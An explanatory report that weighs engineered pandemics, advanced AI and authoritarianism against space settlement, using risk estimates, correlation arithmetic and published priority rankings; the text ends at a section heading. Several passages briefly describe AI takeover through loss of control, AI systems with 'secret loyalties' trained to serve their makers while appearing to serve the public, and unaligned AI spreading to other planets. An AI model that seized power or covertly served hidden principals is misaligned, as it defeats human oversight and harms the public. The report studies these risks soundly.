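# Ranking existential risks against space settlement: engineered pandemics, advanced AI and authoritarianism

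## What is being ranked, and by which criteria

The usual definition of an existential risk, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers and donors have tried to rank these risks because money and trained people are scarce. Advanced AI, engineered pandemics and lasting authoritarian rule come near the top of most published rankings, and settling other planets comes far lower. Advocates of settlement disagree because they think living on more than one planet would protect humanity against all these dangers at once.

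Three of the candidates are dangers and the fourth is a proposed protection, so it makes sense to rank extra work on each rather than the candidates themselves. Extra work means a further year of research, or a further million dollars, spent on preventing pandemics, making AI safe, keeping power in check or bringing a settlement closer. A settlement's value as a protection depends on which catastrophes it would help somebody survive. Most of that value therefore comes from the same risks that the other work tries to reduce directly, and it falls if that work succeeds.

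### The terms

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they leave behind. Extinction leaves a world without humans. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never regain civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value, and nobody can change it. Such a dystopia is a case of lock-in, meaning that a state of affairs, like a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse.

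The dystopian form of existential risk is easy to overlook. *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019) quotes Bostrom's definition, which covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential, but then shortens it to a range from the destruction of civilisation to the extermination of life on Earth. The shorter version would exclude a stable world tyranny with working hospitals and power stations, so authoritarian rule would be left out of the comparison from the start.

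The risks from AI and authoritarianism overlap. Advanced AI could lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain power that people cannot take back. It could also lead to extreme power concentration, in which a small group, probably using AI, gains power that others can no longer check. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours files both under AI in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. Here it is cleaner to count power concentration under authoritarianism and only loss of control under AI. This avoids counting the same catastrophe twice. The distinction also matters for space settlement, because a settlement might well escape a dictator in cases where it could not escape an AI system.

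Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument for it is based on how many people could live in the future. 80,000 Hours assumes one generation per century, so another 100 million years would hold a million generations. If only people now alive count, a nuclear war that kills everyone is about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people and is followed by civilisation's recovery. It is incomparably worse once everyone who might have lived later is included.

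This affects settlement more than it affects anything else in the ranking. A few thousand people on Mars would not save the billions who die on Earth. They would only turn extinction into near-extinction. Preventing an engineered pandemic saves the present generation as well as later ones, so somebody who rejects longtermism can still care a great deal about pandemics, but has little reason to pay for a settlement as insurance.

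Space settlement means people living permanently off Earth, as distinct from visiting or keeping a research base. In *The nutshell kings*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2022) complains that critics treat objections to Mars as objections to the whole project, when people could also settle asteroids and artificial habitats. For this report, whether settlers could live without help from Earth matters more than where they live. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, distinguishes being permanent, which a settlement can be while still trading with Earth, from being able to survive an interruption of essential imports. A self-sufficient settlement could survive indefinitely and rebuild if supplies from Earth stopped for good. By Turyshev's account, its people would have to raise healthy generations and renew their own machinery without essential imports. A colony that imports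 its medicines and control electronics would survive the loss of Earth only until its stores ran out.

Space governance, the rules and institutions for activity in space, is a separate field. Someone who works on it need not favour settlement and may want to slow it down.

### The case for a second planet

The argument for settlement is old and quite simple. As long as everyone lives on one planet, one event can kill everyone. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* traces the argument through several advocates before criticising it. The astronomer Carl Sagan held that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", and gave survival as the reason. Elon Musk has cited the same idea as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars. Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) gives the most general version, which is that Earth's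 biosphere is a single system and "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity". In his later essay, Ćirković adds that humans already have weapons that could destroy their planetary habitat, and that this threat will last as long as they have only one habitat.

Ćirković also appeals to natural disasters. He cites a traditional figure of about one in 100 million per year for an asteroid impact that ends humanity. At that rate, extinction on Earth is nearly certain over a billion years, but the chance over the coming century is one in a million, which is too small to make settlement urgent. The case for working on settlement now therefore has to rest on dangers that people create.

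Suppose two worlds each have a 10% chance of being destroyed over some period, and that these chances are independent. The chance of losing both is then 10% of 10%, or 1%, which is a tenth of the risk of total loss with only one world.

Now suppose that the worlds share 90% of the danger. Write p for the chance that a catastrophe destroys Earth and c for the shared part. Once Earth has gone, there is a probability c that the same catastrophe takes the other world with it. In the remaining 1 − c of cases the other world still runs its own risk p. The chance of losing both is

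p(c + (1 − c)p) = 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 9.1%.

The second world lowers the chance of total loss by less than one percentage point, and further worlds don't help much. If a shared catastrophe reaches all of them, the chance of total loss for n worlds is cp + (1 − c)pⁿ, and adding worlds does not reduce the term cp.

| Shared part of the danger (c) | One world | Two worlds | Ten worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
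| 0% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 10% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The difference grows with time. On a single planet with a 10% risk every century, humanity has about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty centuries. If it instead starts with two worlds that each face this risk independently, adds one every century and resettles any it loses, the chance of losing all of them at once is 1% in the first century, 0.1% in the second, and so on, for a total of about 1.1% over all time. The claim that a spreading species could last more or less forever rests on this arithmetic. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), an astronomy paper, uses similar reasoning to argue that extinction is inevitable at a fixed risk per unit of time, but that the threats to a spacefaring species shrink as it grows.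 But if the worlds share 90% of the danger, each century carries at least a 9% chance of total loss however many worlds there are, and the odds of lasting fifty centuries rise only from 0.5% to about 0.9%.

### Which dangers are shared

So everything depends on c, which differs from one danger to the next. Ord accepts the arithmetic for independent worlds but limits how far it applies, because some risks are correlated, meaning that if they strike one planet they are more likely to strike the others. Some risks, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, are close to independent across planets. Disease, war, tyranny and the permanent locking-in of bad values are partly correlated. In his view, two risks are almost completely correlated: unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and vacuum collapse, a speculative change in the state of empty space that would destroy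 everything it reached. Ord concludes that settlement would help with existential risk but fall well short of removing it.

He also writes that the argument for many worlds applies only to independent risks. This is slightly too strong, because a second world still removes nearly half of a risk that is half shared (see the 50% row). But Ord is right that the benefit shrinks as correlation rises. It falls in proportion to 1 − c and is almost gone by the time a risk is "almost completely" correlated.

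His classification is a judgement, not a measurement of c, and parts of it are open to dispute. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall replies that a hostile AI system travelling as information needs somebody at the other end to receive it, and that some settlers would cut themselves off on purpose. A commenter on the essay answered that such a system could send a probe. Whoever is right, c depends partly on how settlers choose to live, not only on the danger itself.

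Another argument for giving settlement special treatment rests on the link Sagan drew between it and the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the coming period. Thorstad calculates how much the value of reducing risk depends on that hypothesis. If every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r, or four centuries of value at a risk of 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth a tenth of a century. But if the 20% risk lasts for only two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, the same cut is worth about 16 centuries by his formula.

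This mostly does not affect a ranking, because the value of the future multiplies both the benefit of preventing a pandemic and the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe. There would be an exception if settlement itself ended the time of perils. Thorstad doubts that it could, because people who think present risk is high mostly blame human-made dangers such as bioterrorism and misaligned AI, which he expects to cross the solar system fairly easily. Ćirković replies that light-years of distance would give warning, but that applies to civilisations spread over many stars, which Thorstad thinks are many millennia away.

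### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

How should one compare work on such different things? 80,000 Hours look for problems that are big, neglected and solvable. In the more usual vocabulary these are scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little is already being done) and tractability (how much progress extra effort buys). Written as ratios, the factors multiply to the quantity that a donor or a job-seeker wants to know:

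good done per extra unit of work = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more work) × (% more work per extra unit).

The first bracket is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good that one more unit of work does.

Neglectedness is a criterion because the same sum adds proportionally more to a small budget than to a large one. 80,000 Hours compares the United States, which has about 40 million people in relative poverty and spends $1.7 trillion a year on welfare, with the 800 million people in extreme poverty worldwide, for whom all countries together give under $200 billion in aid. That is about $42,500 per person in the first group and less than $250 in the second.

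The criterion is marginal impact, meaning the good done by the next unit of work, and the size of the whole problem is only one part of it. Suppose solving 1% of problem A does 100 units of good, while solving 1% of problem B does 10. A already has a budget of $10 billion, and B has $100 million. For both, 1% more money solves 0.1% of the problem. An extra million dollars then does 0.1 units of good on A and 1 unit on B, although A is ten times as large. If extra work on A changed nothing, A would rank last however severe it was.

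Settlement fits this scheme awkwardly, because its benefit has a threshold. If supplies stop for good, a colony that makes 90% of what it needs still dies, only later. An extra unit of work can, however, raise the chance that a self-sufficient settlement exists by the time a catastrophe comes.

### The survival share

Even a settlement that is ready in time helps only if the catastrophe does not reach it. The survival share is the fraction of catastrophes on Earth that a self-sufficient settlement would escape. In the two-world model it equals (1 − c)(1 − p), the chance that the danger is not shared multiplied by the chance that the settlement avoids a disaster of its own. If p is 10% and c is 90%, the survival share is 9%, so the settlement reduces a 10% risk by 0.9 percentage points, to 9.1%.

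Turyshev uses a similar quantity, multiplying the probability of an event by the settlement's chance of surviving it. Christopher Lankhof's *Security Among the Stars*, an essay from a 2022 research fellowship, takes a similar approach and considers the risks one at a time. What counts as escape depends on the risk. Settlers escape a pandemic if they survive and can rebuild, but to escape a permanent tyranny they must also stay outside its control.

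For each catastrophe, the benefit of extra work on settlement is then the probability of that catastrophe, times its survival share, times the increase in the chance that a self-sufficient settlement is ready. The total benefit is the sum of these products minus any danger the settlement itself creates. Suppose direct work on pandemics would cut their risk by 1% of its current level. To do as much against pandemics, settlement work would have to raise the chance of a settlement being ready by 11 percentage points if the survival share is 9%, or by 1.1 points if it is 90%.

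The probabilities come from published estimates. The survival share needs separate estimates for pandemics, AI and authoritarian rule, because each would reach a distant colony by a different route. The chance of readiness depends on dates and costs, and also on refuges, which are places built or kept so that some people survive a global catastrophe. Refuges can also be on Earth. Ćirković grants that refuges and food stocks on Earth could prolong humanity's life, though he thinks people could do much of this more efficiently in space. Settlement should be credited only with survivors that a refuge on Earth would not have saved. The danger created by settlement must then be subtracted, and some critics of settlement put it very high. If that danger exceeds the sum of the products, extra work on settlement does net harm and ranks below doing nothing.

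## Where published rankings place the four candidates

All four candidates have at some point appeared on 80,000 Hours' list of the problems where an extra person can do the most good. In 2026 the website divides this list into "core problems" and "emerging priorities". The core problems are loss of control, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics, followed by great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. The emerging priorities include space governance and the moral status of digital minds. Space settlement is in neither group.

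The order within the top three means little, since the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd calls them "nearly tied" in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. The rank of the emerging priorities is less clear. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* placed them directly below the top three and above great power conflict, but the website's menu lists them last. They are more speculative than the core problems, but Todd thinks the right person might do even more good by pioneering one of them.

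80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its order is wrong in some ways. It also draws on research and advice from groups such as the funder Coefficient Giving and the research organisation Forethought, so agreement among these groups is weaker evidence than if each had reached its view independently. Since April 2025 it has stopped investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI, so settlement's absence may reflect old research more than a recent decision against it.

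Rankings also depend on values. According to 80,000 Hours, someone who cared only about people now alive, but expected AI to transform the world by 2030, could plausibly still put AI and pandemics first. Space settlement would rank low on that person's list.

### How the list changed

80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016. That year, it rated work on AI risk over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries, its lowest-rated area, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Pandemics have been near the top for just as long.

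Settlement and authoritarianism joined the list with much less research behind them. In a post probably from 2020, 80,000 Hours listed problems it had not investigated properly. Six advisers suggested problems, and the staff leaned towards including any that two of them named. The staff put "risks of stable totalitarianism" and "governance of outer space" in an upper group of problems that might prove as pressing as the official priorities. They put "space settlement and terraforming" in the group below, alongside ageing and economic growth. They thought work on this lower group was likely to be "somewhat less effective" for the long-term future, a much milder verdict than the present gap suggests.

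They reasoned that independent colonies were "likely centuries away" and that other challenges were more urgent, though they accepted that colonies might let humans survive a deadly catastrophe on Earth. They made a partial exception for research into whether settlement would be good or bad.

The post gives no calculation for "centuries". The staff even suggest, in the entry on governing outer space, that AI or atomic-scale manufacturing could bring another industrial revolution within a century and allow settlement to begin sooner than now seems likely. *Security Among The Stars* also argues that settlement may be closer than people assume, and that it could make extinction less likely at a manageable cost if done properly. The low placement rests mainly on the post's estimate of the date, so it would be much weaker if that estimate is wrong.

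The latest large change came in June 2025, when 80,000 Hours replaced its entry on stable totalitarianism with one on AI-enabled power grabs, which it ranked near the top (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*). The older entry relied on the economist Bryan Caplan, who worried that world government, better surveillance or much longer lives could help a totalitarian regime last. The new entry covers people in companies, governments or armies using AI they control to take and keep power. They might do so through "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to serve the public but has been trained to serve its makers.

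80,000 Hours said it wanted to focus on the scenarios most likely to be severe and urgent, and to include small groups that gain dangerous control without being totalitarian in the traditional sense. So authoritarianism rose partly because the organisation redefined the problem. A lasting tyranny that did not depend on AI would still be an existential catastrophe, but it no longer has its own entry among the main problems. 80,000 Hours also says it does not know how likely or severe AI-enabled power grabs would be. Since so few people work on them, extra work might be worth more than work on AI takeover, or the problem might look smaller once more people have studied it.

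### Why governing space ranks above settling it

The main argument in 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* for ranking the rules for space above settlement itself comes from Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste*. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. If humanity could have a billion good years in space, arriving ten years sooner would add one part in 100 million to that future. Raising the chance of a good future in space by one part in 100 million would be worth as much, and looks much easier. 80,000 Hours therefore advises against prioritising faster settlement if speed makes a good outcome any less likely.

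Bostrom's argument treats speed and safety as separate goals, which is reasonable if the point of settlement is to fill the galaxy. But if the colony is meant as insurance, settling earlier itself reduces risk, because a catastrophe on Earth could be final until a colony exists. Bostrom's comparison does not count against hurrying for that reason. The benefit then depends on how much risk the colony removes, which in turn depends on its survival share.

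The positive case for governance is that early rules sometimes last, an effect known as lock-in. The US Constitution, for example, has survived while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. If settlement happens gradually, a founding document or an extension of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 might be just as durable. 80,000 Hours also considers a much faster route, in which self-replicating probes settle a large part of the reachable universe after a single wave of launches. Whoever decided what those probes carried could fix the settlements' values for an extraordinarily long time.

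Arms control in orbit could also make war between great powers less likely, even if nobody ever settles space. Armed forces use satellites to detect missile launches, so a country that lost its satellites in a crisis would be less sure whether it was under attack, and might escalate.

Even so, 80,000 Hours recommends the field only "sometimes". Later decisions may override today's rules, and the countries and companies that lead the negotiations mostly follow their existing interests. Transformative AI may also arrive first and change the political order. The organisation thinks wide settlement would be very difficult without the automated engineering that such AI would provide, which is another reason for it to rank AI first.

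### A more favourable placement

Greaves and Tarsney (2023) rate settlement more highly in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They ask which kinds of work can do more good in the far future than the best available work can do in the next hundred years, which they take to be something like handing out bednets against malaria. They conclude that most of the work with a fairly robust case for passing this test aims to reduce technological risks, such as those from AI and biotechnology. The most plausible of the few exceptions they find are space settlement and patient philanthropy, which means investing money now so that altruists can spend it much later.

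Their argument for settlement is mainly that an earlier start would leave humanity with permanently more resources, and it has little to do with insurance. On Earth, faster growth only brings humanity sooner to a limit set by the planet. In space, starting earlier raises the limit itself, because the universe is expanding and the number of galaxies within reach falls every year. This argument would favour work on new propulsion technologies, test bases on the Moon and Mars, and lobbying for bigger space budgets.

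Greaves and Tarsney mention Bostrom's view that making settlement likely matters more than making it fast, although they say he gives only minimal argument for it. If he is right, the main lesson is to prevent extinction and similar catastrophes. But people could also try to avoid a future in which humanity survives but chooses to stay on Earth, for instance by designing laws that make settlement attractive to every country involved.

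None of this contradicts 80,000 Hours. Greaves and Tarsney say in a note that they mainly ask whether an intervention beats the near-term benchmark, not whether it beats reducing existential risk. If, to use invented numbers, a million dollars did 1 unit of good through bednets, 5 through settlement and 500 through preventing pandemics, settlement would easily pass their test and still rank far below preventing pandemics.

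They add that anything that passes the test is probably the best choice for somebody, such as a person with no better option. A rocket engineer who would make a poor biosecurity researcher might be an example. But a donor who can give to any cause is not in that position.

### What the risk estimates measure

The best-known probabilities in this field are Ord's, from *The Precipice*. He discussed them with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He estimates that over the next hundred years, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 from all causes combined.

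Ord's 10% figure for AI combines two guesses. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity will lose control of its future. Someone who accepts the second guess but thinks such systems are almost certain to arrive this century would put the risk at about 20%.

Ord's total of 1 in 6 is based on the assumption that humanity will respond to the dangers. If people kept mostly ignoring them, he would put it at 1 in 3. A ranking can use either figure, as long as it uses the same one throughout. Measuring a settlement against the 1 in 3 and pandemic prevention against the 1 in 6 would make the settlement look about twice as useful as it is.

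Lasting authoritarian rule has no separate estimate here. Subtracting AI, pandemics, war and climate from the total leaves about three percentage points for everything else, including authoritarian rule and all unforeseen dangers. Caplan has published an estimate for lasting totalitarianism, but it covers a thousand years instead of a hundred. 80,000 Hours therefore can't have based its high ranking of power concentration on an agreed probability.

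Ord reassessed the risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book. He thought climate risk had fallen, since emissions were no longer on the worst path and scientists had largely ruled out the most extreme climate responses. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw pandemic risk changing in both directions, because researchers had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI language models could help people make pathogens.

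Ord's view of AI was also mixed. Companies had moved from game-playing agents that knew nothing of human values to models trained on vast amounts of human writing, but the largest companies on Earth had joined the race. In a later interview with The Generalist, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the total risk at roughly 1 in 6.

Other estimates come from groups. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) polled people at an Oxford conference on the subject, who were not a neutral sample. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds.

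| Estimate | Period | What counts | AI | Engineered pandemics | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 (medians) | to 2100 | extinction | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | next 100 years | any existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (medians) | to 2100 | extinction | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (medians) | to 2100 | extinction | 0.38% | 0.01% | 1% |

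AI ranks above engineered pandemics in every row, but the size of the estimates varies widely, so the order looks more reliable than the sizes. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is over 300 times that of the superforecasters. Part of the difference is that Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of 300.

The superforecasters gave about a 9% chance that, before 2100, some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. That is nine times their figure for extinction. A colony works as insurance only if Earth fails to recover, so calculating its value from the 9% figure would greatly exaggerate it.

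Estimates that cover different time periods are also hard to compare. Todd reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, sees a 10–20% chance of extinction from AI within 30 years. Ord's 10% covers a century. If that risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 3% in 30 years, so even Hinton's lower figure is about three times as high. Todd also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That number cannot go in the table because it comes without a time period or a definition of the outcome.

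A third mistake is to treat one author's figures as data. Ord warns readers not to take his numbers as completely objective or precise, because he means them to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* adds that people may still anchor on them too strongly. Thorstad is more critical, arguing in *Exaggerating the risks* that Ord does not give enough support for his pandemic figures, natural or engineered. He points to estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, many of which are orders of magnitude lower, though he thinks these also have little credible support. Ord might concede some of this, as he told Wiblin and colleagues that his discussion of each risk would not compel a reader to accept his number.

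A lower estimate of pandemic risk would not by itself strengthen the case for settlement over pandemic prevention, because it would reduce the value of preventing an engineered pandemic and the value of surviving one by the same factor. Both would matter less relative to work on AI risk.

### The ceiling on natural risk

The risk from natural dangers, by contrast, can be estimated from humanity's long record of surviving them. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance is about 37%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 82%. Ord concludes that the risk per century is probably below 1 in 2,000 and estimates it at about 1 in 10,000. The argument also covers undiscovered natural dangers,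 provided they have not been growing.

Supervolcanoes make up nearly all of that estimate. Ord gives asteroids and comets 1 in a million and exploding stars 1 in a billion. He puts natural pandemics at another 1 in 10,000, but the record is a less certain guide to that risk because modern life has made people safer in some ways and more exposed in others. The record is also mainly evidence about extinction. It is weaker evidence against a natural disaster that would end civilisation but leave some people alive, because farming and cities have existed for only about 100 centuries.

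If a self-sufficient settlement already existed and protected humanity against every natural catastrophe but nothing else, it would eliminate the 1 in 10,000 risk that Ord assigns to natural causes. His total risk for the century would fall from 16.67% to 16.66%. Removing 0.3% of the risk from engineered pandemics, or 0.1% of the risk from AI, would have the same effect. Even if the total were only 1%, as the superforecasters think, perfect protection against natural disasters would lower it only to 0.99%. Natural dangers as a whole, like asteroids alone, therefore add almost nothing to a settlement's value as insurance this century.

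### Money and people

Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reported Ord's estimate that the world spent more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks. At the time, the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

Todd thinks about 1,000 people do research on aligning and controlling AI, while companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in making it more powerful. 80,000 Hours estimates that at most 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks of all kinds. Todd estimates that only tens of people work directly on stopping anyone from using AI to concentrate power. One more researcher adds 0.1% to a field of 1,000 but 2% to a field of 50. If the two problems were equally big and equally tractable, the extra person would do 20 times as much good on power concentration. This largely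 explains how power concentration can share the top of the list without an agreed probability.

80,000 Hours puts spending to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year. Todd, using wider categories, puts philanthropic funding for pandemic prevention at $1 billion, and all spending aimed at making the worst pandemics less likely at probably under $10 billion.

Spaceflight gets far more money than work to prevent engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours puts government space budgets at about $70 billion a year and values the private space industry at just over $300 billion. An extra million dollars would increase the $70 billion by 0.0014%, but it would increase the $1–2 billion for engineered pandemics by 0.05% to 0.1%. By this measure, pandemic prevention is 35 to 70 times as neglected as spaceflight.

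That comparison understates how neglected settlement is, because most of the $70 billion has little to do with it. Weather satellites, for example, do not help anyone live on Mars without supplies from Earth. If 2% of the money, or $1.4 billion, went to problems like recycling air and water indefinitely or making spare parts off Earth, settlement would be about as neglected as engineered pandemics.

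But a narrow count would exclude progress that other customers pay for. The cost of launching a kilogram has fallen over four decades from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and settlers would benefit whatever the rockets were for.

Whether space governance looks well staffed or almost empty depends on how the field is defined. 80,000 Hours counts 400 to 500 people working directly on it, but fewer than five who research it with the long-term future in mind, together doing perhaps one full-time job.

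A space colony provides no insurance until it is self-sufficient, so the value of spending another million dollars on settlement depends more on the full cost of reaching self-sufficiency than on how little people spend today. By contrast, one more pandemic researcher can publish a useful result within a year or two.

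## Whether a settlement would escape an engineered pandemic

Suppose someone releases an engineered pathogen on Earth, by accident or on purpose, when a settlement on Mars is already self-sufficient. Whether the settlers escape depends partly on the ships that fly between the two planets and partly on what sort of pathogen could kill everyone on Earth.

### How a pandemic could kill everyone

Natural diseases have killed many millions of people, more than 50 million in the 1918 flu alone, without coming close to causing human extinction. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) points out that to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade detection and treatment. Evolution also tends to select against the deadliest strains, because a pathogen that kills its host quickly has less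 time to spread.

That trade-off does not limit someone who designs a pathogen. Rabies kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, and the 1918 flu reached virtually every human community, but no known disease is both that deadly and that widespread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie fear that biotechnology could combine traits that natural selection keeps apart. Disease has wiped out other species, mostly amphibians but also a rat on Christmas Island. Among humans, the Western Abenaki of north-eastern America lost 98% of their people to European diseases.

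Even if a pandemic killed 98% of people today, 160 million would survive. If 7,000 people are enough to continue the species, which is near the top of the range Ord cites, a pandemic would have to kill all but about one person in a million to cause extinction. Famine and disorder would kill some of those who escaped the disease, though the survivors would have food stores meant for far more people. The pathogen would also have to reach island communities, ships at sea and polar stations, and enter every country that closed its borders, because one successful quarantine anywhere would prevent extinction.

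Critics of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate argue that for it to be right, such a pathogen must be biologically possible, somebody must want to make it and be able to do so this century, and every medical and political response must then fail. The maker would also struggle to test it, since no animal is a perfect substitute for people and human trials on the necessary scale would attract attention. A government could perhaps hide such trials, but it has little use for a weapon that kills its own citizens.

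Millett and Snyder-Beattie think a government could still want a deadly pathogen as a deterrent. The critics answer that a nuclear power can prove it has a bomb by exploding one, whereas a government that proved it had a pathogen would help others prepare a vaccine. This is a good objection where governments are rational, but it applies less to an accident in a secret weapons programme, or to a group like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought biological weapons to cause extinction. Ord's figure also counts unrecoverable collapse, so the disease would not have to kill quite as many people.

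Two calculations by Millett and Snyder-Beattie give probabilities far below 1 in 30. One starts from a published estimate that accidents in American laboratories have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a global pandemic. They double this to include deliberate misuse, multiply by four to include other countries, and assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 ends in existential catastrophe. The resulting risk of existential catastrophe is between 1.6 and 80 in a million per century.

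The other uses the record of wars and terrorist attacks, in which deadlier events are rarer by a fairly regular ratio. For chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Extending the pattern to attacks and wars that kill over five billion people, and assuming that a tenth of these lead to extinction, gives an extinction risk of 50 to 140 in a million per century. Ord's figure is about 240 times the top of that range.

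Neither calculation is reliable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and the second method extrapolates a curve far beyond any event on record. Both also rely on past data, so they leave out the spread of cheaper and more powerful biotechnology, which is the main reason for concern. Still, they suggest that 1 in 30 requires a large change from historical conditions.

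A pathogen could kill everyone on Earth only if it got past every quarantine there. The pandemics that make a settlement necessary are therefore more likely than ordinary ones to get past the settlement's defences too.

### The voyage as quarantine

An infection can cross an ocean only if the chain of people passing it on lasts as long as the voyage. *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam* (Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith, 2024) simulates such chains on ships. In its basic simulation, a ship carries 100 people, none immune, and one has a hypothetical respiratory virus. An infected person becomes infectious after about five days and stays infectious for about five more.

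If each infected person initially infects eight others, the virus almost always survives a voyage of 33 days or less. But it soon runs out of people to infect, and the outbreak typically ends within 35 to 55 days. A virus that spreads more slowly, with each person infecting about two others, is more likely to survive a longer trip. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith find that influenza is extremely unlikely to survive a voyage of more than 100 days with 100 people aboard, however fast it spreads. Infections could more easily survive the shorter crossings of Columbus's time. In *Reply to Uzoigwe*, they estimate that the Santa María would have had roughly a 25% chance of bringing smallpox or measles to the Americas if it had left with one infected person.

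A flight to Mars takes at least six months. *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019) concludes that pandemics "would be unable to spread from Earth". This is nearly right for something like influenza on a small ship.

Ships would also leave rarely, because Earth and Mars line up for an efficient flight only about once every 26 months. Most pandemics would therefore begin when no ship was about to depart. Suppose all departures fall within one month of each cycle, and doctors discover a new pathogen three months after its release. The chance that a ship leaves between the release and the discovery is then 4 in 26, or about 15%. If discovery takes a year, the chance is 13 in 26, or 50%.

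Better transport would weaken this barrier. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith found that, among ships arriving in San Francisco between 1850 and 1852, steam cut the typical journey from Panama from 63 days to 20 and raised the typical number of passengers from 53 to 196. Both changes helped infections survive the trip, and faster rockets with bigger crews would have the same effect. The Moon is a few days away and open to traffic all year, so settlers there would have to impose their own quarantine.

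### What could get through

The most obvious way for an engineered pandemic to reach a settlement is through an infection that stays hidden for longer than the voyage. People with HIV can feel well for years, and the chickenpox virus can lie dormant for decades before returning as shingles. A crew might carry a similar infection to Mars without anyone falling ill on the way. Such a slow disease would also give people on Earth more time to find a treatment, but only if somebody noticed it.

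Quarantine before departure can fail as well. In 2020 the crew of the Echizen Maru, a fishing trawler, spent 14 days isolated in a hotel and tested negative for COVID-19 before going to sea. MercoPress (2020) reported that after 35 days at sea, 57 of the 61 crew members had the virus. An Argentine health official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *At sea for 35 days, sailors mysteriously contract coronavirus* said the crew had had no contact with land and their supplies came only from the port of Ushuaia.

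Contaminated supplies could explain the outbreak on the trawler, but so could a single infection that the tests missed. In Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith's basic case, outbreaks of 35 days are quite normal. The same outbreak on a ship to Mars would probably have ended months before landing, so the trawler is better evidence against two-week quarantines than against six-month ones.

Cargo is a separate problem because some microbes can survive without a host, and bacterial spores can last for decades. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Antarctic stations set incoming cargo aside for 72 hours and disinfected it, according to *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*, and at least 1,000 people at 38 stations stayed free of the virus through the winter of 2020. *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people* reports that 36 people at a Chilean station tested positive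 on 22 December that year. *How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism* calls the virus's arrival "practically inevitable" because people kept travelling to and from the continent.

The stations depended on that traffic. A self-sufficient settlement could stop it once news of a pandemic arrived, although the settlers would have to turn away ships full of refugees, possibly including their own relatives. If they let the pathogen in, it could spread through the shared air of their sealed buildings, and they might be few enough for one outbreak to infect nearly everyone, as happened on the trawler.

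### Accidents and attacks

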